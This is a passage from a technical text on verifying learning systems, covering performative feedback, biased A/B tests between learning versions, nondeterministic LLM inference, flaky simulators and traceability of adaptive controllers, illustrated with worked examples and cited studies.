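Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they wrote the rule for how applicants would react, so they chose $\varepsilon$ themselves. Measuring it in the field is harder because other things also change the data. In the video example, comparing viewing before and after the first release gives $(15 - 10)/10 = 0.5$. If a holiday had also added 2 minutes of viewing, the same calculation would give 0.7. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this as the normal case and models the data as partly a response to the model and partly the result of outside change.

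Randomisation can separate the effect of a prediction from that of an outside event such as a holiday, because the holiday affects everybody while only some people receive the prediction. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes running randomised trials during data collection, so that developers could detect an effect before releasing a model.

The measured influence of a platform's choices can be substantial. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who estimated that moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing. The second slot averaged about 0.023 clicks per showing, so the platform's ranking alone raised clicks by 21%. A system that learned from those clicks without accounting for position would attribute some of the effect of its own ranking to the advert's appeal.

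A more recent experiment also tracked what the platform did next. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

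The campaign was meant to reduce late-night viewing, but late-night viewing rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The effects lasted for weeks after the platform removed the boost. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, and that it showed them more once the reminders produced evidence of that interest.

Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. If the campaign worked only through those additional 16% of users, they must have increased their late-night viewing by about 90% of the average user's late-night viewing. That is a lot for a single boosted video, so it is plausible that the recommender amplified the effect. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the campaign may also have changed what people looked for, and the researchers did not freeze the recommender for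 some users to separate the two explanations.

### Loops that run through other systems

Most large products contain several learned components, which can affect one another. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues draw on Google engineers' experience of running such products. They call the basic difficulty entanglement, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines many inputs, so a change in one can alter the weight the model gives to all the others when it retrains.

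When models are entangled, improving one can make the combined result worse. Suppose one model's estimates are 3 units too high, and another team has trained a second model that subtracts 3. If the first team corrects its model, the combined result becomes 3 units too low. The first team may not know that the second model exists, because other teams can read a model's output from shared files without telling anyone. A tester trying to isolate the system then has no reliable list of its components.

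A hidden feedback loop arises when two systems influence each other through the world. Sculley and colleagues imagine a web page where one system selects products and another selects reviews. If the product system improves, people click differently on the reviews, and the review system learns from those clicks.

We can extend the video example to show why separate tests miss this. Let the two systems make predictions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and let the average response to the first be

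$$10 + 0.5\,\theta_A + 0.7\,\theta_B$$

with $A$ and $B$ swapped for the second. If a tester holds $\theta_B$ at 0 and lets the first system retrain, its predictions go 10, 15, 17.5 and on towards 20. The second system passes the same test. When both retrain together, each goes 10, 22, 36.4 and onwards, exactly as in the divergent case above, because the two responses add up to 1.2.

Testing the pair together would reveal the problem, as a closed-loop test did for the physical plants, and this is possible when one company owns both systems. But Sculley and colleagues point out that the loop may also connect two investment firms whose models trade in the same market, and neither firm can include the other's model in its tests.

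### Two versions that learn from each other

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the average results. Holidays do not bias the comparison, because they affect both groups at the same time. However, the test requires each user's behaviour to depend only on the version they receive. This condition fails if both versions retrain on the same pooled data, because each then learns partly from results the other produced.

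Suppose a service recommends one of two shows. Users click on the first 5% of the time and on the second 10% of the time. A greedy version of the service always recommends the show with the better record so far. After an unlucky start, it settles on the first show and never collects the data that would correct it. An exploring version picks a show at random one time in ten and otherwise recommends the one with the better record.

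| | Clicks when each learns alone | Clicks when they pool data |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy version | 5.00% | 10.00% |
| Exploring version | 9.75% | 9.75% |

With pooled data, the greedy version learns about the second show from the other version's experiments without taking the losses that come from experimenting, so it wins the A/B test. Once the company gives it to everyone, neither version is exploring, and the greedy version can get stuck again when new shows arrive.

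In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods, with 10 new items in each period so there was always something left to learn. After 10 periods of random recommendations, they compared pairs of algorithms. One algorithm recommended at random, one had access to users' true preferences, and two learned from past choices. In the worst cases, pooling exaggerated the rate at which users accepted recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

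Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias in a large commercial recommender. The company had assigned whole countries to one of two versions, and the new version promoted recently published content. Viewing of recent content also rose in countries that kept the old version, and it rose more where tastes overlapped more with those in countries that got the new one. We would expect this if data from the new version had influenced the old one. But this is a correlation across countries, and they acknowledge that it isn't rigorous proof.

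A biased test may still rank two algorithms correctly. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows when this happens for bandit algorithms, a simplified kind of recommender that repeatedly chooses among fixed options. The paper compares them by regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Pooling the two algorithms' data preserves their ranking if the worse one explores too much, but reverses it if the worse one explores too little. For example, a greedy algorithm's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds when it learns alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with an algorithm that explores.

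Pooling can also mislead a version that has less data about its users. If version B shows toy adverts only to parents, and version A has no data on who is a parent, A will learn from the pooled data that toy adverts do well and will show them to everybody. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates such a comparison and finds that the harm to the version with less data lasts for the whole test.

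### An attempt to measure the interference

To measure this bias directly, researchers need to know how one version would have behaved without the other. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *BAFF*, using a system that bids for advertising space. They first gave a new model all the traffic for two days, which produced a reference model that had learned only from its own results. For the next two days, the old and new models shared the traffic. They then trained more copies of the new model on different selections from the shared records and compared them with the reference for three days.

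| Training data | Cost per click | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, no interference | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
| Everything from both models | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| Only the new model's records | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Filtered by bid price | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |

The filter removed records in which the old model had bid more than the new one would have. The aim was to reproduce the reference, so a lower cost is not an improvement here.

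These results are weak evidence of interference, because the intervals overlap and the test covered one advertiser for a few days. In the third row, a model that learned only from its own records missed the reference by almost as much as the model with pooled data. Interference cannot explain that gap. It might be due to the smaller amount of data, or to the reference having learned from different days.

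The simulation by Oh and colleagues is more convincing. Its measure of how far each model's choices departed from the reference was 6.61 with pooled data, 0.80 with separate data and 0.51 with the best filters. Those filters kept about 22% of the other model's records, selecting them mainly by whether both models had chosen the same advert. In the live test, however, the filter that came closest on cost used only the bid price, so companies can't simply copy a setting that worked elsewhere.

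### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to let each version learn only from its own users, but this gives each version less data. If a model's error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, a version that gets 5% of users will have about 4.5 times the error it would have with all of them. The version that gets the other 95% will have almost the same error as it would with everyone. Brennan and colleagues warn that this creates a new bias against the smaller group. Companies can avoid the imbalance by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis, but both versions still learn from less data than they would after a full release. Li and colleagues note that storing data and training models twice becomes expensive for a company that runs many tests at once.

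In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) keeps the pooled data but gives less weight to records that a version would have been unlikely to produce itself. This method worked well in simulations. In practice, a company would have to estimate how likely each version was to produce each record, which Brennan and colleagues think may be difficult.

When whole groups are randomised, each version learns mostly from data from its own groups. This works to the extent that the groups have separate tastes, and the country experiment suggests that countries are only partly separate. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, grouping similar users removed less bias than separating the data, but it avoided the bias that comes from learning from less data. Grouping also made the estimates less precise. If a test randomises a million users by country and they live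 in 20 countries, it has only 20 units to randomise.

A company can also give everyone one version for a period and then switch to the other. Each version gets all the traffic while it runs, but the periods may differ in other ways, such as the season. The first version can also affect the second version's results. A user may see a product under the first version and buy it under the second, and a learner may start the second period with what it learned in the first. Engineers can reset the learner between periods, but they can't make users forget what they saw.

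## Reproducibility: why restoring the software does not restore the run

A run is one complete history of a learning controller in its surroundings, from a stated starting point. If a controller fails on the third day of a run, engineers will need more than the same software to reproduce the failure. They will also need to restore the computation, so that the same inputs lead to the same arithmetic, the learned state from just before the failure, and the surroundings the controller was reacting to.

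Engineers have three standard tools for this:

| Tool | What it restores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | The code, including the update rule | The learned state and the hardware |
| Random seed | The random numbers that the software draws | Rounding, timing and chance events outside the software |
| Snapshot | The learned state at the moment of saving | Whatever happens to the controller afterwards |

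A program calculates its supposedly random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. These tools can restore the surroundings only if they are software too.

### Rounding errors in the computation

Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

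Such differences matter when a system has to choose between two nearly equal options. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word. At a setting called temperature zero, it always takes the token with the highest score, so there is no random draw for a seed to fix, and the same request should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that it often doesn't. The lab gave a frozen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

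The cause was the load on the server. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. When the lab kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42 at best.

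Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences affect test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, equivalent to fewer than three answers. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. On a set of 500 problems, switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers reduced the same model's standard deviation from 1.04 points to 0.12 but did not eliminate it.

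The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab replies that these calculations give identical results every time for an identical batch, whichever thread finishes first. The lab's explanation is more convincing for a single server, because its fix worked. It also fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, who deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) accepts the lab's account and notes that seeding controls only the randomness of sampling. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software can produce different outputs on different processors, so a test record should include the hardware.

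Rounding can also affect what a system learns. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its own outputs. One program generated the answers and another calculated the updates, and the two rounded differently. The reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the lab either made the two programs agree exactly or applied a standard statistical correction for the mismatch. The rounding differences were therefore harmful only when the update rule did not correct for them.

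A run can be repeated exactly even when the model is learning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two separate reinforcement-learning runs with identical training curves. The developers achieved this by seeding each random choice, fixing the order of additions and switching several software libraries to deterministic settings. Generating text this way was about 34% slower on average, and they recommend it mainly for debugging. They could repeat the whole run because the model's environment was software they controlled.

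### Simulators that don't repeat

Simulated surroundings can vary too. Engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail with the same software and input. Many driving simulators produce flaky tests because the physics engine, the cameras and the controller run as separate processes. If one of them is slightly late, the controller may brake a moment later and meet different traffic from then on.

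*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that tests in CARLA, a popular driving simulator, varied significantly even with the same initial conditions and history of events. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, classed 31.3% of benchmark scenarios as potentially flaky in CARLA and none in the MetaDrive simulator. Their follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did find 3 flaky scenarios among 1,000 in MetaDrive. Simulators evidently differ a great deal in how repeatable they are, and even in a good one, a rare difference may appear only after many repetitions.

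The worst figures come from *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023), which studied five test set-ups. Up to 74% of the generated tests were flaky in some configurations, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026). Amini and colleagues also found that rerunning tests could change the number of failures a testing program detected.

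Valle and colleagues studied two systems whose results vary between runs for different reasons. One is an industrial program that assigns lifts to passengers. Its simulator is deterministic, but it searches for good assignments partly at random, so fixing its random seed should make its runs repeatable. The other is a small simulated mobile robot, where the variation comes mostly from physics calculations, image processing and message delays. Fixing the seed of the robot's controller would not remove variation from these sources.

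They also looked for the shortest part of each failing test that still produced the failure. The shortened tests often failed more consistently than the originals because they left out stretches where chance could change the outcome. This helps when debugging a frozen controller, but with a learning controller the omitted stretches may contain the experience that led to the failure.

Sometimes testers cannot tell whether two runs had the same surroundings. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it actually placed in a scene. Two tests with the same settings might therefore contain different traffic without the records showing it.

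### What a snapshot needs to contain

A snapshot is better than a log for restoring a learned state, because engineers don't have to repeat the history that produced it. If they save the toy heater's learned state of 1.25 after the first hour, any copy that loads it will order 3.20 units of heat at 18 °C, even though the copy has never run with a window open.

Engineers can easily save too little, though. Suppose a learner keeps the average result of each option, and an engineer saves the averages but not the number of tries. An average of 0.5 may come from 2 tries or from 200. Learners with these two histories behave identically until the next success, which raises the average to 0.67 after 2 tries but only to 0.502 after 200. A complete snapshot must therefore contain everything the update rule uses, including counters, stored memory and the current position in the sequence of random numbers.

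When the plant is simulated, a snapshot can restore the controller's surroundings as well as its software. Engineers testing a real aircraft can return to the same altitude and speed but not to the same gust of wind. If the controller acts on a group of users, engineers can't undo the users' earlier experience with it.

### A learner that can settle on opposite answers

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives a reward with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.5. The learner tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. If the averages are equal, it picks one at random.

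| Result of the first two tries | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A pays, B fails | 0.3 | It stays with A for ever |
| A fails, B pays | 0.2 | It stays with B for ever |
| Both fail | 0.2 | It stays for ever with whichever option pays first |
| Both pay | 0.3 | It may switch several times before settling on either |

When A fails and B pays, A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B's average will fall as B sometimes fails, but it will never reach 0, so the learner stays stuck on B, like the greedy recommender in the A/B test example. Over the next 1,000 choices it will earn about 500 payments, while a copy that settled on A will earn about 600.

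This is path dependence, a lasting effect of early chance events on later behaviour. If we start two copies of the learner with the same code in the same surroundings, there is a 12% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.2) that their first two tries alone will commit them permanently to opposite options, even though neither copy has malfunctioned.

"The same surroundings" can mean two things here. If it means the same chances of payment, the copies can end up with different policies. If it means the same sequence of payments, they will end up with the same policy, provided they also break ties the same way. A tester with a simulator can arrange the same sequence by seeding it, but this can be misleading. With a seed under which A happens to pay first and B to fail, the test will end with A every time, however often the tester repeats it. The test is perfectly reproducible, and it hides the fact that at least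 one run in five goes the other way. (How many seeds a test needs is a separate question.)

The value of a snapshot depends on when the engineers take it. Every copy that loads a snapshot taken after a decisive pair of tries will settle on the same option, even if the later payments differ. The engineers can't use a snapshot taken before the first try to predict which option a copy will settle on.

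### When early differences fade

In many learners, the effects of early random disturbances fade. In the adaptive-gain example from the discussion of isolation, with $b = 2$, each correction halves the error in the learned number. If two copies are subject to the same disturbances, the difference between their learned numbers also halves at each step, so an initial difference of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.0001 after ten steps. If the disturbances differ, the learned numbers keep fluctuating, but old differences still fade and new ones don't accumulate. An engineer could restart this controller from a slightly wrong state and get nearly the same behaviour within a few steps.

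Learning therefore prevents repeatability only where early differences persist or grow. With $b = 9$, where the same rule diverges, a difference of 0.1 grows to about 0.93 after ten steps, but a tester would probably notice the divergence first. The problem is harder to notice in the two-option learner because each copy looks steady once it has settled.

Occasional exploration would make the two-option learner forget an unlucky start as well. If it picks at random one time in ten, a copy that has settled on B still tries A about once in every 20 choices. A's average is fairly sure to have risen above 0.5 after about 100 tries of A, which take about 2,000 choices. A web service might make that many in a second. A health app that makes two decisions a day for one person would need almost three years, so for that person the effect of an unlucky start would be practically permanent.

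### Does it help if the algorithm is deterministic?

Some engineers attribute poor reproducibility to the environment rather than the controller. Jacklin (2006), in the NASA slides *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, points out that most controllers are deterministic but the environment they learn in varies. An adaptive algorithm should behave predictably if it starts from the same conditions and receives the same history of inputs. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, agrees that designers can make adaptive control deterministic in theory, for example by starting from predetermined weights, but adds that turbulence and noise still make its behaviour hard to predict in practice.

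The objection is right about the algorithm. If engineers record every input, they can feed the recording to a fresh copy and recover the learned state exactly, which lets them find a programming mistake without waiting for the same weather. The work on language models shows that they may first have to make the software add numbers in a fixed order, but that problem is solvable.

But replaying a run is an open-loop test, which is different from repeating the run. If the engineers correct the code and the new version takes a different action, the recording can't show what would have happened next. The two-option learner meets Jacklin's condition completely if it breaks ties by a fixed rule, because the same payments then always lead to the same choices. Its final policy still depends on luck, but the variation now comes from outside the controller, where a tester has less control over it.

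Jacklin also concedes that a controller may have to restart during flight. It would then begin from its initial values in an aircraft that may already be damaged, and a test that starts at take-off would not cover that combination. Loading a snapshot taken before the damage might be no better. Jacklin thinks testers can account only partly for variation in the environment, since adaptation is meant to cope with situations that nobody foresaw.

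### Three health trials

Clinical trials with learning algorithms show how hard it is to restore a run that involves people. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, draw on three trials in which they took part themselves. In each, a reinforcement-learning algorithm decided whether to send a person a message, and updated itself as the results came in:

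- HeartSteps encouraged physical activity and made a decision five times a day.
- Oralytics encouraged people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well and made a decision twice a day.
- MiWaves aimed to help young adults use less cannabis and also made a decision twice a day.

Ghosh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reproducibility. Design reproducibility means that developers can rerun the algorithm's development and evaluation, including its simulations, and get identical results. Deployment reproducibility means that the same inputs and the same learned state lead to the same decision in real use, and that someone can check this from records. Inference reproducibility means that analysts can obtain consistent findings from the trial's data. Ghosh and colleagues concentrate on design and deployment because others have already written a lot about inference.

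In one deployment of HeartSteps, recent step counts sometimes arrived too late for a decision, so the algorithm used estimates instead. The system didn't log these estimates and overwrote them when the real counts arrived. If the algorithm acted on an estimate of 4,000 steps and the database later showed 6,500, an analyst who replayed the decision with 6,500 might get a different answer and wrongly suspect a bug. Although replacing estimates with true values normally improves a dataset, it destroyed the only record of what the algorithm had used, and later analysts could not reconstruct the parameters behind its decisions.

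In Oralytics, data from the electric toothbrush came late when people docked it badly or the wireless connection failed. Some data never came, because the toothbrush had no storage and was a commercial product the team couldn't change. When the algorithm couldn't get the data it needed, the system chose among the available options at random with equal probability. People still received a decision, and the rule was known in advance, which makes the gaps easier to analyse than if staff had improvised.

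During the MiWaves pilot study, the algorithm ran on the same machine as the software that delivered the messages, and the two competed for memory until both crashed. A monitoring system recorded the crashes, so analysts know when they happened. The developers also discovered that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. They corrected it while the study was running and gave the new code its own version number. Analysts can therefore attribute each decision to the right version, but a version number doesn't by itself remove anything the algorithm had learned under the faulty code.

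Ghosh and colleagues respond with a three-phase workflow. In the design phase, developers use data from earlier deployments to build a "digital twin", a simulation of the people and their circumstances. They vary the strength of the treatment's effect, the differences between people, the drift over time and the amount of missing data, then compare candidate algorithms under each combination. In the second phase, they connect the chosen algorithm to sensors, apps and servers, test the whole system with artificial data and a small group of users, then release it. In the third phase, analysts study the results and use them to improve the next version.

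Most of the practical advice concerns the second phase. Teams should keep development separate from live use and give each component its own computing resources. They should log every input, output, learned state, update and source of randomness, with timestamps from the device, since messages can arrive late. They should also keep the exact data used for each decision, including estimates, and store corrected values separately. The advice also covers version control, monitoring and a predefined response to failures.

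They also advise designing the algorithm to run without manual changes, because in a clinical trial it is part of the treatment. This was difficult to follow strictly in MiWaves, where leaving a known bug in place would have kept the treatment constant but made it worse.

In one check that is especially useful for a learning controller, the Oralytics and MiWaves teams recalculated the learned parameters offline after each update and compared them with the logged values. A mismatch would have revealed a missing input while there was still time to find it. If the HeartSteps team had run this check during that deployment, they might well have noticed the missing estimates.

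The evidence for the workflow comes from its authors' own experience, and they did not compare teams that used it with teams that didn't. They acknowledge that it has limits, since a manufacturer may change how a wearable counts steps without telling anyone, and a small device may have too little storage for a full record. Even a perfect record only allows the same run to be replayed. If an unlucky first week led an algorithm to settle on the wrong kind of message for one person, the replay would reproduce that choice. Whether a second trial with new people would reach similar results is a separate question, which they call replicability.

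### Getting the same answer from fresh data

Instead of restoring the data, a designer can try to make the result insensitive to which data the learner happened to receive. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) describes the aim as an algorithm that gives the same result even if researchers don't share their training data. The formal definition comes from Impagliazzo and colleagues in 2022. As *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) states it, an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $\rho$-replicable if, for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

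$$\Pr_{S_1, S_2, r}\big[\mathcal{A}(S_1; r) = \mathcal{A}(S_2; r)\big] \ge 1 - \rho$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent samples from $\mathcal{D}$, and $r$ is the algorithm's internal randomness. The runs on $S_1$ and $S_2$ use the same $r$, which *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) compares to sharing a random seed. With $\rho = 0.05$, the two runs must give exactly the same output at least 95% of the time.

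The shared seed is essential. Suppose an algorithm must decide whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, and it answers "60%" if more than 55% of its flips are heads. If the coin's true rate is exactly 55%, two runs will disagree about half the time, however many flips each uses. Now suppose the algorithm draws its threshold at random between 50% and 60%, and both runs use the same draw. With 20,000 flips each, their estimates will typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points. The runs disagree only if the threshold falls between the two estimates, which happens about 4% of the time (0.4/10). *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) confirms that high replicability is impossible without shared randomness, even for estimating a coin's bias. Some looser versions of the definition also require shared randomness.

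This example also shows why replicability is expensive. The gap between two estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so halving the rate of disagreement takes four times as many. *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (2024) proves that no method can avoid this kind of cost. To distinguish coins with rates $p_0$ and $q_0$, where $q_0$ is the larger, a replicable algorithm needs in the worst case a number of flips at least proportional to

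$$\frac{q_0}{\rho^2\,(q_0 - p_0)^2}$$

For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, this is $60/\rho^2$. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the requirement grows, not the actual number of flips. Reducing $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the worst-case requirement by 100. The corresponding bound on the average requirement grows only tenfold, because an algorithm can stop early when the answer is clear. *Stability is Stable* (2023) describes a general method for making a moderately replicable algorithm more replicable. The method's data requirement also grows roughly with $1/\rho^2$.

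A replicable learner would be useful to a tester. Two devices with the same seed would probably reach the same learned state from different samples of the same population, so a verdict on one would usually apply to the other. But the designer also has to prove that the learner is accurate, because an algorithm that ignores its data and always chooses B is perfectly replicable.

The definition also assumes that both samples come from the same distribution, which is hard to ensure in a decision loop. Once two copies of a controller take different actions, they collect different kinds of data. The two-option learner that settles on B gets no more results from A, and no amount of further data from B will bring it back into agreement with the other copy. To use these methods in a loop, a designer would first have to make the copies collect comparable data, for example by trying both options a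 fixed number of times before either copy may choose. During that period, the controller would have to take some actions even when they look worse, which is acceptable when choosing adverts but often not when treating patients or flying aircraft.

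## Traceability: why a complete log may not explain a decision

Engineers who have logged every input to a learning controller and can replay its run exactly may or may not be able to explain a decision, depending on what they mean by tracing it.

Learning during use weakens both requirements traceability and causal traceability. Requirements traceability, which DO-178C calls for, links requirements to code and tests. Reviewers use these links before release to find unimplemented requirements and code without a matching requirement. Causal traceability links a decision to the events that produced it, and investigators need it after an accident.

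### Why a weight has no requirement of its own

A programmer writes each line of ordinary software for a purpose and can record that purpose beside it. Training adjusts all of a neural network's weights together to reduce one overall error, so nobody chooses any single weight to meet a particular requirement. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes symbolic artefacts, such as scripts, from trained artefacts, such as weights. Unlike reading a script, reading a network's weights is not enough for an engineer to work out what the network does.

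The toy heater shows the problem even though it has only one learned number, $\theta$. Suppose the heater must bring the room close to 20 °C within an hour and, to protect the wiring, must never order more than 7 units of heat at 16 °C. It calculates its order by dividing the warming it needs by $\theta$, so both requirements depend on $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$, it orders 6 units at 16 °C and passes the wiring test. After an hour in the large room with the window open, $\theta$ has fallen to 0.75, and the heater would order 8 units. The wiring requirement is still linked to the same line of code and the same passed test, but the heater passed that test with a value of $\theta$ it no longer uses.

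The engineers could attach a condition to the link, stating that the wiring requirement holds as long as $\theta$ is at least 0.86. The heater can check this after every update. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) proposes something similar for telephone networks, where software would store the assumptions behind each automated decision and watch for changes that invalidate them. This is easy for the heater because the condition is a single inequality. For a neural network with thousands of weights, finding the condition may be as hard as verifying the network again.

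Even a frozen model can be hard to trace if somebody else maintains it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. GPT-4's users had no public list of changes and no way to select the earlier version. If a company had tested its product on that version, its trace links would have pointed to a model it could no longer run.

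### How far back a cause can lie

To trace a decision to its causes, we need to follow the plant and the controller together. Let $s_t = (x_t, \theta_t)$ be the joint state, which combines the plant state and the learned state. The plant, action and update equations then become a single equation:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, w_t)$$

If a small event changes the joint state by $\delta s_0$, the change $T$ steps later is approximately

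$$\delta s_T \approx J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta s_0, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}(s_t, w_t)$$

Each $J_t$ is the sensitivity of one step, or how much a small change before the step alters the state after it. The effect of an early event on a late decision is the product of the sensitivities in between, multiplied at the end by the decision's sensitivity to the state.

When the state is a single number, each sensitivity is also a single number. If every sensitivity is 0.5, about one millionth of the original change remains after 20 steps. If every sensitivity is 1.25, the change grows to about 87 times its original size. These are the factors from the adaptive-gain example with $b = 2$ and $b = 9$, ignoring the minus sign in the second case.

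If each step multiplies a change by 0.5, less than 1% of the change remains after seven steps, so an investigator can ignore anything much older. If the factor is 1.25, changes grow, and the important event may be too small to appear in the log. For example, if the log rounds a sensor reading and is wrong by 0.0005, that error grows to nearly 4 after 40 steps, so a replay from the log would reach a quite different state from the original run.

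The next example shows why the state has to be joint:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row gives the plant's next state and the second row gives the next learned state. A change in the learned state alters the action, which alters the plant, which alters what the controller learns next. Through this loop, the change grows to about 43 times its original size after 20 steps. An engineer who looked only at the learned state's direct effect on itself, the 0.5 in the bottom corner, would wrongly conclude that changes fade quickly.

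The product describes the effect of small changes, but some decisions don't respond to small changes. Slightly changing one of the two-option learner's averages usually doesn't change its choice, but it can reverse the choice when the averages are nearly tied. To explain such a choice, an investigator has to ask what would have happened if the history had been different.

### Why did the learner choose B?

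Suppose the two-option learner picks B at round 1,000, although A is more likely to succeed. The log shows that A failed on its first try, B succeeded on its first try, and the learner never tried A again. The immediate reason for the choice is clear, since B's average was above zero and A's was zero.

The claim that A's early failure caused the choice depends on what would have happened if A had succeeded. The two averages would then have been equal, and the learner would have tried A again at some point, at the latest after B's next failure. The log contains no results from those later tries because they never took place.

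Two engineers could fill this gap in opposite ways. If one assumes that A would have kept succeeding after a first success, the learner would have settled on A, and the early failure explains the choice of B. If the other assumes that A would never have succeeded again, the learner would soon have gone back to B, and the early failure made no difference. Both assumptions fit the log because it contains only one result from A. To choose between them, the engineers need a model of A's results from a source other than the log.

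*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates two questions an investigator might ask about an event. The first is about a replay, in which the controller doesn't learn from the event but then learns from the same later data as before. The second is about an intervention, in which the controller doesn't learn from the event and then gathers new data itself. The two questions have the same answer when the dataset is fixed, but Rege proves that the answers can have opposite signs in a simple two-step decision problem.

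For example, suppose a delivery service's usual route is on time 60% of the time and an untried route would be on time 90% of the time. The service estimates these rates at 60% and 55%. One late delivery lowers its estimate for the usual route to 50%, so it switches to the untried route and learns how reliable that route is.

| | Estimate for usual route | Estimate for new route | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
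| What happened | 50% | 90% | 10 points |
| Replay without the late delivery | 60% | 90% | 0 points |
| Intervention without the late delivery | 60% | 55% | 35 points |

The late delivery looks harmful in the replay because it made an accurate estimate worse, but the intervention shows that it was useful, since the service would never have tried the better route without it.

More replays would not necessarily help. Rege proves that an engineer could know the probability of every possible later history, and how the changed controller would respond to each one, and still be unable to answer the second question in general. The engineer would not know how the change would alter those probabilities.

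Logged data can answer the question if the engineer knows the update rule and how the controller chooses its actions, and if the controller influences later data only through those actions. That last condition fails if another program reads the controller's estimates directly, as with the shared model outputs that Sculley and colleagues described. The original controller must also have been able to produce any history that the changed one could. The two-option learner breaks this requirement because it never retries A, while a copy that ignored the first failure would.

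Exploration helps here. If the learner picks at random one time in ten, its log will contain about 50 results from A after 1,000 rounds, enough to estimate A's chance of paying to within about 7 percentage points. Engineers can also give extra weight to stretches of the log that resemble what the changed learner would have done. If the original learner chose A 5% of the time and the changed one would choose it 95% of the time, each logged choice of A counts 19 times as much. But three choices of A in a row occur in only one stretch in 8,000, so a single log will have few relevant examples of longer stretches. Rege's guarantee concerns the probabilities of whole histories, which engineers could estimate well only from many runs.

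The gap between the two answers also shrinks when the controller learns slowly. In the two-option problem that Rege analyses, it shrinks at least as fast as the square of the learning rate, provided the learner keeps choosing both options reasonably often. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make the gap roughly a hundredth as large, so a replay would be a good approximation.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

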